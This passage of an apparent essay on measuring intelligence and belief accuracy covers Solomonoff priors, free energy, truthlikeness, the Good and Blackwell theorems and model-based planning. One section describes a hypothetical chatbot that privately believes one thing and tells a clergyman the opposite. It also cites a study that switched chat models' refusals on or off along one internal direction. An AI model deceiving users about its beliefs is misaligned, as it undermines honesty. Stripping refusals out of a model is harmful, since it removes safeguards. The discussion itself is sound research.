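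*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. If testers put existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, every sequence becomes long, and the predictions hardly depend on the machine. Neth objects that predictions from different machines converge under Solomonoff's ideal method, which no computer can run, but don't always converge under methods that a computer can run. The reply also doesn't solve the problem for an agent like Leike and Hutter's AIXI, which never collects the data that would correct it.

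Others have looked for a natural machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's size, and expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. A size limit rules out some of the most contrived machines, but they don't prove that the remaining ones give similar results. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) concludes that the choice matters even for simple prediction problems.

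Requiring that the machine and some standard one can imitate each other with short programs doesn't solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter say that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Their calculations also show that a bad machine can meet this requirement. If AIXI sticks to its routine whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the bad machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The standard machine can imitate the bad one with little more than a description of their differences, which is short for a routine such as doing nothing.

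Averaging over machines has the same problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all universal machines produces the same class of priors as choosing one machine, so one has to choose the weights instead of the machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine and measuring complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute a message. That would make the measure less arbitrary, but a tester would have to know the smallest possible machine for each task.

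A more modest solution is to agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a minimal one, with each person's background knowledge added separately. This keeps the constants small and makes the assumptions visible. But agreeing on a machine doesn't show that its weights are the right ones for judging what a system can do.

According to Legg and Veness, a very simple machine gives more weight to abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests, while one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would give more weight to problems like those in the real world. They used a simple machine because the other kind is much harder to build. Someone who wants to know how well a system would deliver parcels has good reason to prefer the more realistic machine, but choosing it is then a way of choosing the tasks.

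### Evidence for one's own model

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues propose that intelligence is the gathering of evidence for one's own model of the sensed world, meaning whatever causes the signals that reach one's senses. The model evidence is the probability that the model gives to those signals. Its logarithm has two parts:

log evidence = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy here means the average log probability of the signals, given the causes that the agent now believes in. Complexity is how far the agent's present beliefs have moved from its earlier ones.

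For example, a route planner gives a tunnel a 20% chance of being jammed. Its camera then detects brake lights, to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 if there is a jam and 0.1 if there isn't. The model evidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the chance of a jam rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%. In bits, the accuracy is −1.13 and the complexity is 0.82, so the log evidence, which is accuracy minus complexity, is −1.94. If the planner had concluded that the tunnel was certainly jammed, its accuracy would have risen to −0.15 but its complexity to 2.32, for a difference of −2.47.

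The total equals the log evidence when the updated beliefs are correct and is lower otherwise. Free energy is this total with its sign reversed. The negative log evidence is also a code length, so a planner with this model would need 1.94 bits to record the brake lights. Özkural argues that minimising free energy is equivalent to minimising the total code length in his measure.

In Friston's theory, an agent can also reduce its free energy through action. It can either change its beliefs to fit the signals or act so that the signals fit its beliefs. In the second case, the match with the world improves because the agent has changed the world or moved to a different part of it.

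This leads to the dark-room problem. Suppose an agent on a busy street sees one of eight equally likely views each minute. Even if it knows the probabilities exactly, it needs 3 bits to record each view. If it shuts itself in a dark room, it can predict darkness every time and needs almost no bits. An agent that only wanted to predict its signals should therefore stay in the room, even if it would starve there.

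The reply is that real agents have prior expectations about the kind of life they lead. An animal's model includes being fed, warm and able to move around, so being in a dark, empty room is surprising. If the model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among the eight street views, each minute in the room carries 6.6 bits of surprise, compared with about 3 on the street, so the animal gets more evidence for its model by leaving. Özkural adds that such an agent would explore its surroundings to reduce its prediction errors, but an agent that already predicts darkness perfectly has no errors to reduce.

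Prior expectations explain why animals leave dark rooms only if those expectations do not change with evidence. After a month in the room, an agent that learned from what it saw would expect darkness and have no reason to leave. An agent that still gave darkness a probability of 1% would want to leave, but its forecasts would be very bad. Its expectation works as a goal, and calling it a belief makes a preference for food and light look like a prediction.

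The reply also makes scores hard to compare between agents. A cave animal that expects darkness would get nearly perfect evidence for its model by staying in the cave. A person crossing a city can do far more but would get less evidence per minute, because a city is harder to predict.

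## Which truths count, and in whose terms

Comparing the cave animal with the person crossing the city is unfair because they predict different things. A tester could instead score every system on the same list of facts, but would then have to decide how much each fact counts.

Suppose one route planner has a million house numbers right but lists a closed bridge as open. Another is right about the bridge but has a thousand of the house numbers wrong. If every fact counts equally, the first planner scores higher. A firm whose vans cross the river all day would still do better with the second, while a firm that delivers on only one side would give the bridge almost no weight. The two planners tie only if the bridge counts as much as a thousand house numbers, and nothing about the city makes that the right weight.

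Even when every item has equal weight, the score depends on how the tester divides up the facts. The closed bridge could be one item on the list, or a separate item for each kind of vehicle on each day of the week. Splitting it into 50 items gives it 50 times the weight without changing anything in the city.

A tester could weight each fact by the decisions that depend on it, much as a scoring rule weights decisions with different thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) mentions the philosopher David Miller's objection that much of the evidence in theoretical science doesn't affect any decision. Governments spent billions to find out whether the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, exists. Under decision-based weights, a route planner that knew the answer would get no credit for it. That's reasonable if we want to know how well it plans deliveries, but the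 tester has to specify the tasks first, as when choosing a scoring rule.

The weights matter mainly if accuracy on one subject can improve without accuracy on another improving too. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an online post from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, reports some evidence that it can. The researchers tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions that a model gets before the user's question) and averaged the results over about ten models. Prompts that made models more accurate at forecasting events did not make them more accurate at academic review. The prompt result is weak evidence, because changing the prompt had only a small effect on forecasting. The average Brier score ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, and from 0.20 to 0.27 across models. The researchers also trained models on one measure of truth-seeking and tested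 them on another. About half the time, the training did not improve results on the second measure or made them worse. They conclude that truth-seeking is a "cluster concept", a family of related qualities with no single scale.

### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that even the best scientific theories were probably false, so he needed a way to say that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. For example, he wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, even if it isn't true, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*).

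His 1963 definition compares what two theories imply. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, B implies every falsehood that A implies, and the two don't imply exactly the same things. This avoids weights, because A has to do at least as well as B on every statement.

Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved in 1974 that the definition doesn't work. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A says it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory B says it is cold, dry and still. A looks closer because, unlike B, it implies the truth that the weather is rainy. But A also implies the falsehood that it is cold and rainy, which B doesn't. B also implies the truth that it is hot or dry, which A doesn't.

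The same thing happens with any two false theories. If A implies a truth t that B doesn't, then for any falsehood f that A implies, A also implies "t and f". That statement is false, and B can't imply it without implying t. If B implies a falsehood g that A doesn't, then B also implies "either g is true or f is false", which is true because f is false. A doesn't imply this statement, because A implies f and would then have to imply g as well. So a false theory can't gain a truth without gaining a falsehood, or lose a falsehood without losing a truth, and by Popper's definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other.

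Counting a theory's true and false implications doesn't measure how close it is to the truth. If weather has three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible kinds, and every false description of all three implies exactly 64 true statements and 64 false ones, whether it gets one feature wrong or all three. Counting only the true implications is worse, because adding any claim to a false theory would then bring it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer than "there are nine planets".

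### Counting errors

Tichý proposed counting errors on a few basic features instead. Theory A then has one error and theory B has three, which is the result most people expect. For a statement that leaves some features open, one option is to average the errors over all the possibilities it allows. Theory A, although false, is then closer to the truth than a statement that rules nothing out, which averages 1.5 errors. Philosophers have suggested other ways to combine the possibilities, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they are far from agreeing on one.

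For quantities, the tester also has to choose a measure of distance. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, imagines someone guessing how many dollars Bob got from his mother, when the answer is 8. A guess of 16 is off by 8 and a guess of 4 is off by 4, but both are wrong by a factor of two, so it is plausible to call them equally close. In another example, a house full of able-bodied people contains 90 legs. A guess of 91 is numerically closer than 94, but Mărginean considers 94 much the better guess because people with two legs each can't have an odd total. He concludes that no single formula can fit all such judgements.

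Closeness to the truth also conflicts with proper scoring. Under the Brier score, someone who is certain that there are nine planets does as badly as someone who is certain that there are nine billion. Graham Oddie proved that, under weak assumptions, every proper rule conflicts with closeness in some case like the following. Suppose that it is hot and rainy. One forecaster is certain that it is hot and dry. Another gives a 50% chance to "hot and dry" and a 50% chance to "cold and rainy". Each of these descriptions has one error, so on closeness alone the second forecaster is no better than the first. But the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the four possible descriptions, is 2 for the first and 1.5 for the second, and lower is better.

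Mărginean replies that the tester can set the weights after finding out the truth and score only descriptions that exclude one another. With a weight of zero on near misses, the two forecasters tie. However, weights that depend on the truth can stop the score from being proper. Suppose a closed bridge will reopen in May, June or July, and a forecaster gives each month a probability of one third. Credences in the months next to the true one get a weight of 0, and the rest get a weight of 1. If she reports her real credences, her expected penalty is 0.519. If she reports 25%, 50% and 25%, it falls to 0.500, so she gains by exaggerating the chance of June.

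### Miller's argument from language

Miller's more damaging objection to counting errors is that the count depends on the words the tester uses. Suppose a community has words for hot and cold, but none for rainy or windy. Instead, it has a word for weather that is "hot if and only if rainy", meaning either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and another for weather that is "hot if and only if windy". These people can describe all eight kinds of weather as fully as we can.

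| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Rainy | yes | yes | no |
| Windy | yes | yes | no |
| **Errors in our words** | | **1** | **3** |
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Hot if and only if rainy | yes | no | yes |
| Hot if and only if windy | yes | no | yes |
| **Errors in their words** | | **3** | **1** |

Both theories make the same claims as before, but B is now closer to the truth. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set of words, because each can be defined in terms of the other. The new words look like complicated combinations of the ordinary ones, but people who grew up with the new words could say the same of "rainy", which is true exactly when "hot" and "hot if and only if rainy" are both true or both false.

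The ranking can also change between two ordinary vocabularies. Suppose the tunnel takes 20 minutes and the bridge takes 23. Planner A predicts 25 and 28, and planner B predicts 20 and 17. If we add up the errors in the two journey times, A is off by 10 minutes and B by 6, so B is more accurate. If we instead use the tunnel time and the difference between the routes, A is off by 5 minutes and B by 6, so A is more accurate. Both descriptions contain the same information. A sends vans through the tunnel, which is quicker, and B sends them over the bridge. A dispatcher who only has to choose a route should prefer A, while one who promises customers an arrival time by the tunnel should prefer B.

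The main reply to Miller is that some vocabularies are objectively better than others. On this view, "hot" and "rainy" pick out genuine properties of the world, while "hot if and only if rainy" doesn't. The philosopher David Armstrong held that we discover which properties are genuine through developed science.

This reply is hard to apply because we may not know which properties are genuine. Suppose a tester learns only that it is rainy and wants to compare theory A with a third theory, on which it is cold, dry and windy. In our vocabulary, A must be closer to the truth, because the two theories disagree only about rain. This doesn't follow in the other vocabulary. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, A has three errors in that vocabulary and the third theory has two. So even a tester who is certain that it is rainy can't use that fact to compare the theories until the choice of vocabulary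 is settled.

The reply also doesn't help much with ranking route planners. If the genuine properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass, then "open bridge" and "traffic jam" aren't among them, and an accurate description in terms of mass could leave out everything a driver needs to know.

Researchers have recently studied whether different systems will form concepts that translate into one another. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a result by Wentworth and Lorell that gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must be translatable. Such a result could help a tester understand an unfamiliar system, but it wouldn't settle which system is closer to the truth. The two weather vocabularies translate into each other perfectly, yet switching between them reverses the ranking.

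### A robot, a dog and a human in one room

Some of the systems being tested may be unable to detect what the tester's chosen vocabulary describes. Gamez imagines a small wheeled robot, a dog and a human in the same room. The robot has only ultrasonic distance sensors, so it can build at most a flat map of objects at its own height. The dog perceives a three-dimensional room with limited colour and a rich distribution of smells. The human perceives more colours and fewer smells, and recognises at a glance that a pattern on the wall is a map.

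Gamez asks whether the real room is the one perceived by the human, the dog or the robot. Physics describes the room as a distribution of elementary particles, but nobody could measure all of them accurately, and it would be unreasonable to mark the human down for failing to predict smells. He therefore scores each of the three on its own internal states. He expects systems with richer senses to do better. A human or a dog can follow a bouncing ball and predict its path, but the robot detects the ball only when it crosses the sensors' range, so its readings change in ways it can't predict.

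This makes the test fairer, but the three scores no longer measure the same thing. If the robot predicts its distance readings perfectly and the human predicts colours imperfectly, the robot may have the better average match while knowing far less about the room.

Describing the system itself also requires a choice of terms. Gamez acknowledges that somebody has to decide which physical states count as internal states and which count as predictions. In a brain, these could be the states of single neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves. In a computer, they could be the variables that a programmer named or the electrical state of the memory chips. He suggests that we may often have to accept an estimate based on a reasonable choice.

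### What counts as an AI's belief

Levine defines an idealised agent's belief exactly, as a probability for each hidden state the world might be in now. The agent's world model gives the probability of each observation in each state, and of each next state after each action. At every step, the agent uses the model to predict the new state, then corrects the prediction with what it observes. The model may not match the world. In Levine's example, a drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address.

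The definition starts from a list of possible states, which nobody has for a trained language model. A tester can look for the model's beliefs in at least four places and get different answers. Suppose a bridge is open. Asked about it, the model says it is 90% sure the bridge is open, but it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 as the first word of its answer. A probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, estimates a 0.95 probability that the bridge is open. Yet when the model plans routes, it avoids the bridge.

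| Source | Credence that the bridge is open | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| What the model states | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the word "yes" | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Internal activity | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Choice of route | below 0.67 | above 0.11 |

The last row assumes that the detour adds ten minutes and that arriving at a closed bridge adds thirty. Avoiding the bridge then saves time on average only if the chance of closure is above a third.

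Stated probabilities are the easiest to collect, but a model may not state what it believes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot in 1543 that reasons privately that the Earth probably goes around the Sun, then tells a clergyman the opposite to avoid angering him. Scoring its answers would measure the accuracy of what it tells clergymen rather than the accuracy of its beliefs.

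The probability a language model gives a word is a prediction about text. Levine explains that developers first train the model to predict the next word or part of a word, which brings its probabilities closer to the distribution of human writing. If most people who write about the bridge wrongly say it is open, a model that predicts their writing well should give "open" a high probability. Even when the model has the facts right, the probability it gives "yes" depends partly on how often answers begin with that word.

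A probe can find a signal that correlates with the truth even if the model doesn't use it. To check, researchers can replace part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different input and see whether its behaviour changes. Levine describes a study that ran this kind of test on several chat models. It found a single direction in their internal activity that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, and adding or removing activity along it switched refusals on or off. Refusing isn't a belief, but a researcher could look for the same kind of evidence about a model's credence that a bridge is open.

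A system's choices reveal its beliefs only to someone who knows its goals. A route planner that avoids an open bridge may believe the bridge is closed, or it may know the bridge is open and be trying to maximise mileage. Levine points out that any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, so no amount of observation can identify the right one without further assumptions.

Herrmann and Levinstein use four criteria for a belief-like internal representation, rather than relying on any one of these signs. The representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know (accuracy), be roughly consistent (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use). They expect many structures inside a model to be approximately coherent, so coherence alone can't show which one is the belief, and neither can accuracy alone.

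Researchers who use accuracy as a criterion for belief, keeping only the internal signals that match the facts, will naturally find that the model's beliefs match the facts. This makes correspondence hard to measure. They could avoid the problem by identifying the signal on simple questions that the model almost certainly knows the answers to, then reading the same signal on harder questions, where it may be wrong. This works only if the model is uniform, meaning that it represents both kinds of question in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity comes in degrees, and they expect real language models to fall somewhere in the middle.

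### Being right and tracking the truth

Two systems can have identical true beliefs but differ in how they would respond to a change. Suppose two planning systems both report that a tunnel is open, and it is. One checks a live camera, while the other repeats a line an engineer typed in last year. Any scoring rule gives them the same score today, but only the first would detect it if the tunnel closed.

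Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), argued that this difference separates knowledge from merely being right. On his account, a person knows something if

1. it is true,
2. she believes it,
3. she would not believe it if it were false, and
4. she would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and it were still true.

He added that she must use the same method throughout. Both planners meet the first two conditions, but the one with the typed line fails the third.

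An ordinary record of forecasts tests the third condition only as far as the world happens to vary. A planner that is always certain the tunnel is open has a Brier score of 0.01 if the tunnel closes on one day in a hundred, and 0.5 if it closes every other day. The planner with the camera scores zero in both cases, so the two look almost equally accurate when closures are rare.

Testers can deliberately change the circumstances, at least in a simulation. Levine gives the example of a thermostat whose connection is switched from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. It had kept the room warm only because it happened to be connected to a heater, and it had no representation of that connection. This is a failure of control rather than belief, but the thermostat's success also depended on circumstances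 that nobody had varied.

This kind of test isn't available for some facts. There are no circumstances in which 7 + 5 is 13, so nobody can check what a system would believe if it were. In the tunnel example, the planner with the camera detects a closure, but if the camera got stuck on yesterday's pictures, the planner would still report that the tunnel was open. Its tracking score therefore depends on how many trials the tester runs with a closed tunnel and how many with a broken camera.

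## Whether more accurate beliefs make an agent more capable

Testing which of two planners has more accurate beliefs measures capability only if the more accurate planner also gets more done. Decision theory gives a good argument that knowing more helps, but one of its theorems explains why no single number can rank every pair of systems.

### Free information

In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed log loss, published a note about why people should act on all their evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle about a racehorse called Eclipse. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and she could look up many other facts about the race. On one view of probability, Eclipse's chance of winning given the jockey alone and its chance given all the facts are both correct, so it's unclear why she should prefer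 to base her bet on the second. Good's answer was that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences.

The shop with the cellar shows how the proof works. A flood ruins £100 of stock, carrying the stock upstairs costs £25, and it rains on 30% of days. Suppose the shop gets a barometer that falls before 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The table splits each action's average daily cost between the two barometer readings.

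| | Barometer falls | Barometer stays steady | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the stock upstairs | £7.75 | £17.25 | £25.00 |
| Leave it in the cellar | £24.00 | £6.00 | £30.00 |
| Cheaper action for each reading | £7.75 | £6.00 | £13.75 |

Without the barometer, the shop has to pick one row and pay its total. With the barometer, it can pick the smaller number in each column, and the sum of those numbers can't exceed either row's total. Good's proof is the same argument for any number of actions and observations.

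The gain is zero when the same action is best whatever the agent observes. Suppose the shop had a poor barometer that falls before 40% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. It would put the chance of rain at 36% when it falls and 27% when it doesn't. Both are above the shop's threshold of 25%, so the shop would still carry the stock upstairs every day, and its costs would stay the same even though its forecasts would be slightly more accurate.

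Good's theorem also concerns what the agent *expects*. Suppose the shopkeeper reads the good barometer backwards, believing that it falls before 10% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones. She expects it to cut her costs to £13.25 a day. In fact, she will leave the stock in the cellar on most wet days, and her costs will rise to £41.25. The theorem still applies to her, because she expects the barometer to be worth having.

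The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published two related arguments in 1931, and one of them comes closer to supporting the claim that more accurate beliefs make an agent more capable. As Torsell reconstructs it, if the probabilities that guide a person's repeated bets match the real frequencies, she will *in fact* earn at least as much with more evidence as without it. So the case for accuracy is strongest when an agent that is already right about the frequencies learns more.

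In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that Good's proof also assumes that making the observation doesn't change the situation. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it's dry, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that she will learn correctly from what she sees and then choose the best action. This rules out a compulsive loser, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst option.

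A further assumption is that the agent's choice isn't evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges each action by how good the news of it would be, so it recommends taking only the closed box. If you could look inside the closed box before choosing, you would then want both boxes whatever you saw, and being someone who takes both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Skyrms concludes that a follower of this theory would refuse to look, even though looking is free.

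Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. Suppose a town has 100 shops, and exactly one shop's cellar floods each year, causing a £100 loss. Each shop pays £1 into a fund that covers the loss. If a free public forecast names the cellar before anyone has paid, the other 99 shops have no reason to contribute, and the named shop bears the whole loss. Before the forecast was issued, shopkeepers who dislike risk would all have voted against it.

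Ahmed and Salow go further in *Don't Look Now*, arguing that Good's theorem may be false. They think you should make your action depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing that. But for an agent like the shop, which can't influence the weather and which nobody is reacting to, Good's conditions hold well enough, and more information is worth having.

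### Comparing two sources

Good's theorem compares an agent that looks at the evidence with the same agent if it doesn't. But to rank two systems, we need to compare agents that know different things. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose.

His answer uses the idea of garbling. Suppose an assistant reads the barometer and phones the result to a second shop, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The second shop's information is a garbled copy of the first shop's, because anyone with the original readings could reproduce it by adding random mistakes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

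1. One source is a garbled copy of the other.
2. Every strategy that is possible with the garbled source is also possible with the original.
3. Every agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well with the original, whatever its starting probabilities and whatever it wants.

The first condition leads to the third because, if you have the original readings, you can add the random mistakes yourself and then act as you would have acted on the copy. The converse, that if one source isn't a garbled copy of another then the first is better than the second for some decision, is much harder to prove. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible readings.

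Few pairs of sources pass this test. For example, a barometer more sensitive than the shop's falls before 95% of rainy days but also before 40% of dry ones.

| Average daily cost | Shop's barometer | Sensitive barometer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the stock costs £25 | £13.75 | £15.63 |
| Moving the stock costs £5 | £5.00 | £4.33 |

When moving the stock is expensive, the sensitive barometer is worse because of its false alarms. When moving it costs only £5, the shop's own barometer is useless, because even a steady reading leaves a 9% chance of rain, so the shop has to move the stock every day. Neither barometer is a garbled copy of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them.

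Economists have proposed measures that rank every pair of sources and match Blackwell's ranking wherever his test gives one. Kosenko (2021), in *Algebraic Properties of Blackwell's Order and A Cardinal Measure of Informativeness*, notes that Blackwell's test alone can't rank "most" sources, and suggests measuring how far each one is from a source that reveals everything. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is the share of rainy days the barometer misses plus the share of dry days on which it gives a false alarm. The distance is 0.30 for the shop's barometer and 0.45 for the sensitive one, so by this measure the shop's barometer is closer to perfect.

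That is the wrong answer for a shop that can move its stock for £5. Minimising the sum of the two error rates is right if rain is as likely as not and both kinds of mistake cost the same. So the measure agrees with one particular decision, although it seems to refer to none. Kosenko acknowledges that many such measures are possible and recommends this one partly because it is simple to compute.

In a starker example, two agents know about different subjects. The market is in one of eight equally likely states, and there is an independent 50% chance of rain. A full description of the day takes 4 bits, 3 for the market and 1 for the weather. X knows only the state of the market, and Y knows only whether it will rain.

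| | Uncertainty left | Right about taking an umbrella | Right about the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| Y | 3 bits | 100% | 12.5% |

Measured in bits, X knows three times as much as Y. X's credences over all 16 possible days also score better than Y's on log loss (1 bit against 3) and on the Brier score (0.5 against 0.875). But Y's beliefs are more useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

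The same thing can happen when both sources are about the fact the decision depends on. This answers the objection that the umbrella example is unfair to the measure because most of what X knows has nothing to do with umbrellas. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an abstract example, recast here as a delivery. A customer is out of town with probability 3/8, at her office with probability 3/8 and at home with probability 1/4, and a driver can try only one address. A neighbour says whether she is in town. He is always right when she is out of town or at home, but on one third of her office days he wrongly says she is out of town.

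A colleague says whether she is at home. The colleague is always right when she is at home, but wrongly says "at home" one time in three when she isn't.

| | Average uncertainty left | Successful deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.91 bits | 37.5% |
| Colleague | 1.25 bits | 50% |

The neighbour's information leaves less uncertainty about where she is, but much of it is about whether she's out of town, and if she is, neither address will work. Rauh and colleagues also report the stronger known result that one source can carry at least as much information as another, whatever the probabilities of the possible states, and still be worse for some decision.

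A better score on one proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee better results in every decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem has a convex curve giving the expected utility of acting optimally at each credence, and that every convex curve belongs to some decision problem. These curves also generate the proper scoring rules, which fits Schervish's result that each rule is a weighted sum of simple decisions. A source that is better for every decision is therefore better on every proper scoring rule, but a source that is better on one rule is only guaranteed to be better on the weighted sum of decisions that rule represents.

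### Forecasts for users nobody has met

A forecaster who publishes a chance of rain doesn't know who will use it. One response is to look for a forecaster who harms nobody, rather than the most useful one. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration, a measure of this kind, in 2023.

The measure covers every possible user whose losses stay within a fixed range, and assumes that each takes the forecasts at face value. A user's regret is what she lost by following the forecasts, minus what she would have lost by taking the single best action every day. The forecaster's error is the largest regret of any user. If it is small, every user does nearly as well as she could have done with one fixed action.

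If a forecaster says 20% every day and it rains on 30 days out of 100, the shop will leave its stock in the cellar and lose £3,000. Carrying the stock upstairs every day would have cost £2,500, so the shop's regret is £500. For a user who could have protected the same stock for just over £20 a day, the regret is nearly £1,000.

The forecaster who always says 30% has a U-calibration error of zero, because each user takes the best fixed action. The forecaster who says 90% on rainy days and 20% on dry ones also has zero error. Those forecasts are miscalibrated, but they never leave a user worse off than a fixed action would, and they save the shop £1,750 compared with the constant forecast. U-calibration is a good safety guarantee for unknown users, but it doesn't measure how much a forecaster can help them.

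### World models that predict well and plan badly

A version of this problem arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns a world model from experience and uses it to choose actions that earn rewards. Engineers usually train the model to predict the next moment accurately, but judge the whole system by the rewards it earns. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues called the gap between these two aims "objective mismatch" and found that more accurate one-step predictions didn't always go with better control.

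A model that makes more accurate individual predictions can still be worse for planning, because a plan chains many predictions together. Suppose one model predicts a van's movement each minute and always places it 1 metre too far north, while a second model is off by 2 metres each minute, north or south at random. The first model looks much better by squared error, which is 1 per minute compared with 4 for the second. But after 100 minutes, the first model's errors add up to 100 metres, while the second's mostly cancel and typically leave it about 20 metres off.

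A model can also be wrong in ways that don't affect the plan. Grimm and colleagues, also in 2020, called two models value equivalent if a planner gets the same results when it uses either one to evaluate its options. For example, two car parks are each ten minutes from the next customer. A van always ends up in the south one, but the model gives the north one a probability of 1. Although the model's log loss is infinite, its journey times and the resulting plans are correct.

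Value equivalence holds only for a given set of plans and goals. If a new customer moves in beside the north car park, the model will start to cause serious mistakes. The more goals and plans a system has to handle, the fewer false models are adequate, until the only ones left agree with the true model on everything relevant. This counts in favour of the correspondence claim, since accuracy matters more for a system with many kinds of task than for one with few.

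### What success needs besides true beliefs

Some systems have no task other than prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* discusses Gamez's suggestion that an AI system's output can count as its prediction, so that predicting accurately is the same as achieving its goal. This works for a program that labels photographs, but Chen doubts that it works for an agent that has several goals or sets its own.

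In Chen's example of the umbrella left at home, good prediction brings no benefit. *On the universal definition of intelligence* also describes a student who realises halfway to school that she will be late, and starts to run. Her ability to predict explains how she knows she'll be late, but not why she runs. Chen adds that if prediction were enough for intelligence, systems that forecast weather and earthquakes would count as intelligent.

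Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, had made a similar distinction much earlier. He argued that intelligence takes more than "passive correspondence" between what is in the mind and what is outside it, and he described four increasingly demanding connections between a model and the thing it represents. For a route planner, they might work like this:

- **Sensory:** its map shows the tunnel as it is now.
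- **Predictive:** it can tell that the tunnel will jam at five o'clock.
- **Decisive:** it can compare the tunnel with the bridge and choose the one with the better result.
- **Manipulative:** it can start from a parcel that has to arrive by noon and work backwards to the steps that will get it there.

A correspondence measure covers the first two. The others also need accurate beliefs about what each action would lead to, as well as a search through possible actions. Yudkowsky was generally sceptical of attempts to find one essence of intelligence, and blamed them on "physics envy".

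An agent can also fail because it hasn't thought clearly enough about its options or what it wants. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. If they consider only dividing it or fighting over it, one person's gain looks like the other's loss. Once they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, each can have everything they care about. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart to Good's theorem, showing that under broad conditions an agent should expect to gain from pausing to refine its values in this way.

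Competence depends on the means to act as well as on intelligence, as with the strength that separated Gamez's two agents with the rock. These means can substitute for knowledge. A firm with three vans could send one by each of three routes and succeed whenever any route is clear, without predicting anything, while a firm with one van would need a good forecast to do as well.

### Where better prediction pays little

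Even an agent that acts perfectly on its beliefs gains more from accuracy in some fields than in others. Tides follow regular laws, so studying them improves an agent's predictions, whereas studying a fair coin doesn't help it predict the next toss.

Many tasks lie in between, and some require a great deal of knowledge for a small improvement. Suppose each of 100 households is at home with probability one half, independently of the others, and a driver has to visit one chosen at random. A planner learns how many households are at home, but not which. Recording that number takes about 4.4 bits on average, but knowing it reduces the uncertainty about whether the chosen household is at home by only about 0.007 bits. The planner therefore has to store about 600 bits for every bit of uncertainty it removes, and a more intelligent planner could not remove more uncertainty with the same information.

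Those few thousandths of a bit raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to about 54%, which means 400 more correct decisions over 10,000 deliveries. The knowledge is valuable if each wrong guess wastes an hour, but if each wastes only a second, collecting it probably takes more time than it saves. Its value therefore depends on the stakes and the number of repetitions as well as on how predictable the task is.

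Low returns on one task don't show that a more capable system would gain little overall, because it might choose a different task or change this one. It could phone the households in advance, or persuade the firm to install parcel lockers so that nobody needs to be at home.

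## Whether a capable agent must have accurate beliefs

Success might require accurate beliefs, even though they don't guarantee it. If it did, a tester could conclude from a route planner's good results that its beliefs about the city were accurate, without identifying which of its internal states are beliefs.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Engineers designing a regulator often model the system it will control, but they had considered this optional. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning roughly that the two match part for part.

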